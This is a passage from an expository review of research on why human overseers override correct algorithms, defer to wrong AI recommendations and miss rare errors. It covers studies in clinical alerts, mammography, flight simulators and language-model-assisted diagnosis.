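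Self-confidence also depends on how easy the target looks. In the 2015 study that varied the bonus, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within 5. The easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. People may also override a model because they want some control over the forecast. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its forecast even slightly.

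When professionals discount algorithmic advice, the reason seems to be a general reluctance to take advice more than an aversion to machines. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. One question was the photograph, and the others concerned Tesla's deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack and Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The online participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy result rests on only three events, though, and the advice was poor for one of them, because it gave sanctions a 12% chance and they came two days before the deadline.

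### Being seen to disagree

A worker may also override a machine to look useful. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen even if everyone is rational.

In the model, a worker predicts one of two outcomes, and a manager sees the worker's forecast, the algorithm's forecast and the actual outcome. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers are less accurate. Workers know whether they are skilled but the manager doesn't, and all of them want the manager to think they are. The firm would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers always used their own judgment.

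Skilled workers cannot remain the only ones who override the algorithm. Suppose half of workers are skilled, skilled workers are right 80% of the time and the algorithm is right 70% of the time. If only skilled workers disagreed with the algorithm, any override would prove that the worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong. Skilled workers would agree with the algorithm 62% of the time and unskilled workers always would, so a manager who saw a worker agree would lower the estimated chance that the worker was skilled from 50% to about 38%. An unskilled worker would then do better to disagree. In the outcome Weitzner derives, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when their own information points the other way, and in some cases the firm's forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's alone would have been.

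Weitzner offers no new data, and the best support the paper cites is an earlier finding that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations. Reputation also cannot explain the experiments above, in which participants bet their own bonuses and had no manager to impress. Researchers could test the theory in a workplace by varying whether the manager can see the machine's recommendation. If workers override mainly to look skilled, they should do it less when nobody can tell that they have disagreed.

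### Alarms that are usually false

Override rates are highest in hospitals, where prescribing software interrupts doctors to warn that a drug may trigger an allergy or interact with another medicine, or that the dose looks wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts.

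Many of these overrides were right, because the alert was wrong or irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts of 20 frequently overridden types and classified only 28 (7.3%) as clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed every one without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers expected these types to be poor, so the figure does not apply to alerts in general, but it shows why some doctors learn from experience to distrust alerts. Unlike the participants in the 2015 studies, who rejected a model that performed better than they did, these doctors are responding to a system whose alerts are usually wrong or irrelevant.

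The danger is that people stop reading the alerts and then miss the few that matter. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that one large Alabama hospital sent to prescribers in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipated false alerts and picked a meaningless override reason from the menu, such as the default.

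Doctors may accept more alerts when fewer of them are unimportant. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant ones. These practices may also have differed from the Alabama hospital in many other ways. Even in these practices, reviewers judged about a third of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often to be inappropriate. Some of those overrides were for drug combinations that could cause heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

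### When an override reflects real knowledge

An overseer may have information about a case that the machine lacks. For example, a doctor may have watched a patient take a drug last month without a reaction, while the software has only the word "allergy" in the patient's file.

The 2015 experiments ruled this out by giving the person and the model the same facts about each student or state. Participants still rated humans as better than the model at finding underappreciated candidates. But in the admissions task, human forecasts correlated only 0.16 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.53 for the model's.

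The claim is more plausible in hospitals. Poly and colleagues found that two of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged across studies from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. These judgments rely partly on the doctor's stated reason, which is weak evidence if doctors often select the first option listed.

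Prescribing records allow a better test. If doctors override alerts because they know that a patient tolerates a drug, they should do so more often for patients who have taken it before. Masud and colleagues found that patients had already received the drug in 70% of cases, so that knowledge could have justified most of the overrides. But doctors overrode almost the same share of alerts whether the patient had a record of taking the drug (98.9%) or not (98.8%). The overrides without such a record may still have been right, because nine in ten of all the alerts concerned a different drug from the one listed as the allergen, and many of those carried little risk. A high share of correct overrides therefore doesn't prove that doctors were judging each case.

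Outcomes can provide a stricter test of whether overrides are justified. Overseers with useful private information should override wrong outputs more often than right ones, but that alone doesn't mean their overrides help overall. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

Applying this test to each overseer separately also helps. Weitzner cites research on bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. Some of the 10% may have had information that the algorithm lacked, and others may have been lucky. If the same judges kept beating the algorithm on new cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

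People sometimes refuse a machine's output for reasons other than accuracy. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish people who reject an algorithm that generally performs better from those who generally prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better. The second group may just be cautious. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, adds that people can resist on principle, for example out of concern for human dignity or agency. Someone who thinks a person should decide whether a prisoner goes free may accept some loss of accuracy. Their overrides of right outputs still count towards *u*, but showing them the algorithm's record would not give them a reason to stop.

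## Why people accept recommendations that are wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Some participants did a task with instruments that were always right and a computer aid that was occasionally wrong, while others did the same task without the aid.

### An experiment in a flight simulator

Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. Their main task was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

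According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, the aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned participants that it could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate, so participants could have caught every failure by checking those.

People with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which its users followed 65% of the time. Only one user followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

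The aid was still useful overall. Over all 100 events, people with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses and people without it averaged 83.7. People without it did better, as the abstract of the 1999 paper reports, but only on the events where it failed. Based on the published averages, people with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events where it worked, about 2 fewer on the events it missed, and about 4 fewer on those it got wrong.

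Participants relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. Each session lasted little more than an hour, so the experiment cannot show how attention and skill fade over months of working with a reliable system.

### Not looking, or looking and deferring

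A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first *weak automation bias* and the second *strong automation bias*. They link the weak form to saving mental effort, because people rely on the computer's cue instead of searching for evidence, and the strong form to excessive trust. A person shows neither if contrary evidence was out of reach or their workload left no time to consult it. As a remedy, putting the gauge in a more prominent place may help a person who did not look, but will do little for one who saw it and deferred to the computer anyway.

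Skitka tried to find out whether people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges or had checked them and discounted what they saw. In three further studies, 200 students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting information. In one study, the computer reported a fire in an aircraft's first engine, while the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. Overall, they favoured neither the computer nor the gauges, and in the aircraft study most followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges.

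This inference is indirect, because weighing two sentences on paper is much easier than watching a gauge while steering. Students also tended to follow whichever source recommended an action, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, when only one did, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The aid in the simulator consistently recommended an action, so some of the errors there may instead reflect a preference for acting over waiting.

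Eye-tracking provides more direct evidence. In a 2026 study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers looked less often and for less time. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this result as preliminary because the study had so few readers and deliberately included many AI errors. The result still fits the weak form well, since readers searched less when the AI showed no mark.

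Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

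Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after such flights were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. These pilots may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may not have looked at all and later filled in the gap in their memory. Researchers cannot tell which happened from an interview, so the line between weak and strong bias is hard to draw in practice.

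### Why people skip the check

Checking a recommendation takes time and effort, and sometimes it isn't worth it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 output in 20 is wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through takes an hour to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. Under time pressure, each minute spent checking is harder to spare. Workers have even less reason to check when they must use their own time but a customer or patient suffers from the error.

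*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped doctors find tumours and polyps but has not clearly helped them with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

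How much effort checking takes may also determine which form of the bias appears. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, in an early study by Skitka's group, all the evidence was easy to see, and people who believed computers to be superior were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted it. In a later study, where people had to look for the evidence, the same belief only weakly predicted their errors, and Skitka's group argued that attention and effort mattered more.

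A second reason people don't check is that they feel somebody else is already doing it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and have found that people often try less hard in groups than they would alone. In the simulator, participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with following wrong instructions was strong, at around 0.6. But participants answered these questions after the task, and someone who had relied on the aid might well describe it that way whatever their reason for relying on it.

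Tests that varied responsibility directly have been less supportive. Skitka ran the simulator again with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing arithmetic problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Each member of a pair may have relaxed, or the arithmetic may have kept the co-pilots busy. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general.

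### Seeing the machine's answer first

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to stay too close to the first answer a person encounters. It could affect even a radiologist who looks carefully at a scan and doesn't especially trust the software, because the software's suggestion shapes what they look for and how they interpret what they see.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that writers on medical AI most often cite for this kind of influence. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

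| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because Dratsch and colleagues compared images with wrong suggestions to images with right ones, and the right suggestions presumably helped. To measure the harm, the experiment would have had to compare readings of the same image with a wrong suggestion and with none, which it did not do.

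*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 56% of the time if the doctor could see its suggestion and 39% of the time if the suggestion was hidden. They sometimes agreed even when it was hidden because difficult cases led both to the same mistakes. The 17-point difference could have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.09).

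The mammography experiment also cannot separate anchoring from trust. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, so they had good reason to follow the AI even if seeing its answer first had no effect on them. The influence may not depend on the adviser being a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

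In the mammography experiment, the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a working AI system. They used the first 10 to build credibility and then made 30% of the rest wrong, which Sánchez notes is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic. As in other experiments with many errors, participants might have accepted wrong suggestions more often from a machine that was usually right. Made-up errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than those of a real system.

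In a trial with a real system for reading lung tissue samples, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and became less accurate in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). The total includes observations in which the AI was right, so 0.2% is not the rate *o*.

### Persuasive mistakes by language models

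A language model presents a wrong diagnosis in the same fluent, confident prose as a right one, often with reasons. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the accompanying diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent wording worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Such a test would have to present the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant versions.

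In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. Their 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

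Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unchanged advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). They also put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group. The advice contained errors in only three of their six cases, so the adjusted gap on those cases would have been about 28 points if the other three were unaffected.

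The physicians in this trial could check the model's advice against their usual reference sources, had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, and did not have to look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted it. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

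*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a newer trial that used the same method with a later model. All 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation by three other models scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Physicians may therefore accept wrong recommendations partly because they can't tell which ones need a closer look.

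Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Their system, CORA, searched medical texts and gave an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, looked at CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then answered again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what they did when either their first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both.

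| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians who gave up a right answer had looked at the sources, and the sources seemed to support the machine's answer. Their mistake therefore fits neither weak automation bias, in which people don't check the evidence, nor the strong form, in which they follow the machine against the evidence. There were few such cases, and supportive sources were not randomly assigned, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

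Evidence from ordinary clinics is still scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who did not. The physicians may have kept their independent judgment, or the assessments may have contained little that they would not have written anyway.

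### When deferring is reasonable

People have good reason to follow an adviser they know is usually right and more accurate than they are. They will sometimes make mistakes by following it, and an experimenter who looks only at those cases will see people abandoning correct views for wrong ones. In diagnosis and monitoring, an adviser can have a record of accuracy that justifies this deference, but it may have no such record on questions with no agreed answer.

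This argument explains much of what happened in the mammography experiment. A radiologist who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy and then saw 10 right suggestions out of 10 could reasonably expect a chance of about 92% that the next one would be right.[^1] Only 70% of the next 40 suggestions were right, but the radiologists had no way to know that in advance. Even at 70%, most of them would have gained from copying the AI. The accuracy rates in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of those 40 images correctly, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%. The first two groups accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but they also misrated about a fifth of the images where the AI was right.

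The case for deferring is even stronger in Chanda and colleagues' study. Their counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about 5 percentage points more often than the physicians who used it. When only one of the two was right at first, it was CORA in 78% of cases, and in 84% of those where a source seemed to support CORA. Physicians lost 17 right answers by deferring to CORA when it was wrong, and missed 61 by failing to switch when it was right. A physician who gave up a right answer because a source seemed to support another had usually made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

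Reasonable deference is still a problem if the person's job is to catch the machine's errors. An overseer who always follows a good aid gets the same results as the aid alone and spends their own time doing it. People in the flight simulator did only slightly better than the aid, getting 88.7 of 100 events right compared with its 88. They would have got about 95 if they had also matched the unaided group on the 12 events where the aid failed.

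The argument does not explain why the students fell short of 95. They knew that the gauges were always accurate, so they had no reason to follow the aid when they saw a gauge reading that showed it was wrong. They might sensibly have skipped the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, but they did not track the target significantly better than the unaided group, and they reported working just as hard. The pilots who shut down an engine are even harder to defend this way, because they broke a rule of caution that they endorsed when asked.

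[^1]: This uses Laplace's rule of succession. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the chance of another success after 10 out of 10 is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11/12.

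## Why monitoring fails when errors are rare

The students in the flight simulator often missed events that their computer aid failed to announce. Many real overseers watch more reliable systems for months, so they have longer to lose concentration and fewer chances to practise catching failures.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. Their only task was to report the double jumps. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance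 decrement*. Most of it had happened by the second half-hour, so preventing it would require frequent breaks.

Mackworth's task resembles the job of an operator watching an automated plant. People who review scans or documents usually set their own pace and have to judge every item, which may help them stay alert. But they still tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Rare targets

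People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as a security officer looks for weapons in X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did.

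A leading explanation is that searchers have two separate thresholds, one for how much an object must look like a target before they report it and one for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and stop looking sooner.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set searches in which about half the images contained a target against searches in which 1–30% did, usually 2–5%. Making targets rarer raised the threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but made no reliable difference to sensitivity. The shift was not reliably smaller among professional searchers than among novices. The true average may be lower than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than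 half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

A higher threshold can be the right choice when errors are rare. The reviewer described earlier, with a *d′* of 1.53, would make the fewest errors overall by catching about 78% of wrong outputs when half of all outputs are wrong, but only about 1% of wrong outputs when 1% of all outputs are wrong. But in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second look, the same shift can lead to deaths.

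The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing. Caruso and colleagues point out that many real searchers get little immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect. But reviewers who get no feedback also don't learn what they missed.

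Inattention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. This is partly compatible with the threshold explanation. Someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, and a signal detection analysis will count part of that change as a higher threshold. But the remedies differ, because asking people to report weaker suspicions won't help much if they were thinking about something else and had none.

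Some errors are much rarer than any in these experiments. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for prohibited items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. For the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the detection rate was only 27%. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

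Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, and nobody was hurt if they missed one, so the 27% doesn't apply directly to airports. The result still matters for any system that makes several kinds of mistake, because each kind is rarer than mistakes overall. In mammography, about 0.5% of examinations show cancer, but one sign of it, distorted breast tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

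*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that radiologists, airport security officers and drivers are all susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. The effect has proved hard to reduce, which is one reason researchers have tried planting test targets among the real ones.

### When other tasks compete

Most overseers have other work besides watching the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how this affects monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

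For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high reliability every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

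So the participants could spot the failures, but apparently attended to the steering and the fuel instead. This may have been partly a sensible use of limited attention. But some people in the constant group had a routine that was always poor, and they had good reason to keep checking it. Overseers may therefore stop paying attention to a machine that performs consistently, even if it isn't especially good, perhaps because nothing in its behaviour prompts them to check it again.

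Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found it among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The claim about training is strong, since it can only rest on the kinds of training researchers had tried. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

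### Fewer errors to learn from

As a machine becomes more accurate, its overseer gets less practice at finding errors and less reward for looking. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs a week, catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 10% of the right ones.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong outputs per week | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overridden | Share of overrides that were justified |
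|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.2 | 19.8 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.6% |

At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer catches a dozen mistakes a week and can learn what they look like. At 0.1%, the reviewer catches one about every eight weeks, and more than 99% of their overrides are unjustified. A reviewer who learns from this will start to dismiss their own doubts, as hospital doctors do with alerts that are usually false.

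The benefit of each check also shrinks. In the earlier example, where an error takes an hour to fix, the reviewer's check saves an average of 3.6 minutes per output at an error rate of 10%, 22 seconds at 1% and about 2 seconds at 0.1%. Few outputs can be checked properly in 2 seconds, so a reviewer who cares only about saving time should stop checking. A developer who has to approve one harmless request after another from an AI agent has much the same incentive. Checking is still worthwhile if a single error could kill people or cost millions of dollars, but reviewers can't see that from their daily experience.

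A more accurate machine can reduce the number of missed errors even if its reviewer becomes less attentive. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 40 errors in 1,000 outputs get through. If a better machine is wrong 1% of the time and its bored reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, 8 get through. But if the better machine malfunctions and its error rate rises to 10%, the bored reviewer would let through 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, twice as many as the alert reviewer of the worse machine.

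The reviewer might also take a long time to notice the change. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the reviewer would catch about 24 errors a week instead of 12, a jump that would happen by chance less than once in 500 weeks. If it doubled from 1% to 2%, the reviewer would catch an average of 2.4 errors a week instead of 1.2. But even at the 1% rate, they would catch two or more in about a third of weeks, so they could learn very little from one such week.

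### An AI system that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They heard each recording, saw two visual displays of it and received a recommendation from the system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests.

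The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half of them normal and half abnormal. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. As an additional clue in the last block, they paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Requiring an answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they defer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help participants catch the AI's mistakes.

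| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than without it |
| 3 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, but lower than without it |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI. In the later blocks, they corrected some of its errors but would have done better without it. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, where participants were 58% accurate, so they accepted 42% of its wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who notices can give the opposite answer.

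After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve overall accuracy, which was about the same in both groups. In the last block, the answer-first group did worse, with 52% right compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in that block as before, so they could still classify the sounds. They lost accuracy when they changed their answers to agree with the AI.

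Participants seem to have blamed themselves for the disagreements. In the answer-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt their own judgment instead of the AI's.

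A rough calculation shows why that could be reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of it. When they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right.[^2] Early signs of trouble would also be easy to miss. The doctor would disagree with the AI on two or three recordings out of ten when it was 90% accurate, and on four or five when it was 60% accurate. But in the last block they would disagree on about eight out of ten, which would be very unlikely if the AI were 96% accurate. Answering first should have made this pattern more obvious, but each disagreement may also have reminded participants that their answer conflicted with that of a supposedly excellent system.

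The trial provides better evidence about the effect of an AI system's reputation than about the effect of long experience using it, because participants saw only ten recommendations before the decline began. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's errors from that of the mismatched displays in the last block. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. The task was easier than real oversight because the AI failed completely within 40 cases and nobody had other patients waiting, but harder because participants couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, as a doctor in a clinic can.

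Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such failures, because they can monitor results across many patients. The earlier numbers support this argument. One reviewer would struggle to notice the error rate rising from 1% to 2%, but a hospital that pooled reports from 50 such reviewers would see the errors they caught rise from about 60 a week to 120. Pooling would help much less if the reviewers had stopped checking or could no longer recognize errors.

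### Losing the skill to check

The most widely discussed recent evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

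If AI caused the whole difference, doctors who had worked with it were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about 6 of every 100 patients. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The centres also carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been hurried or tired. Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI flagging things, in which case their detection rate might recover quickly once they stopped using it.

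Longer studies could separate these explanations, but few exist. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that they usually measured short-term task performance. About 86% reported positive results, but a doctor can perform better with AI today and still become worse at working without it.

People who start using AI early in their careers may never acquire the skill. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

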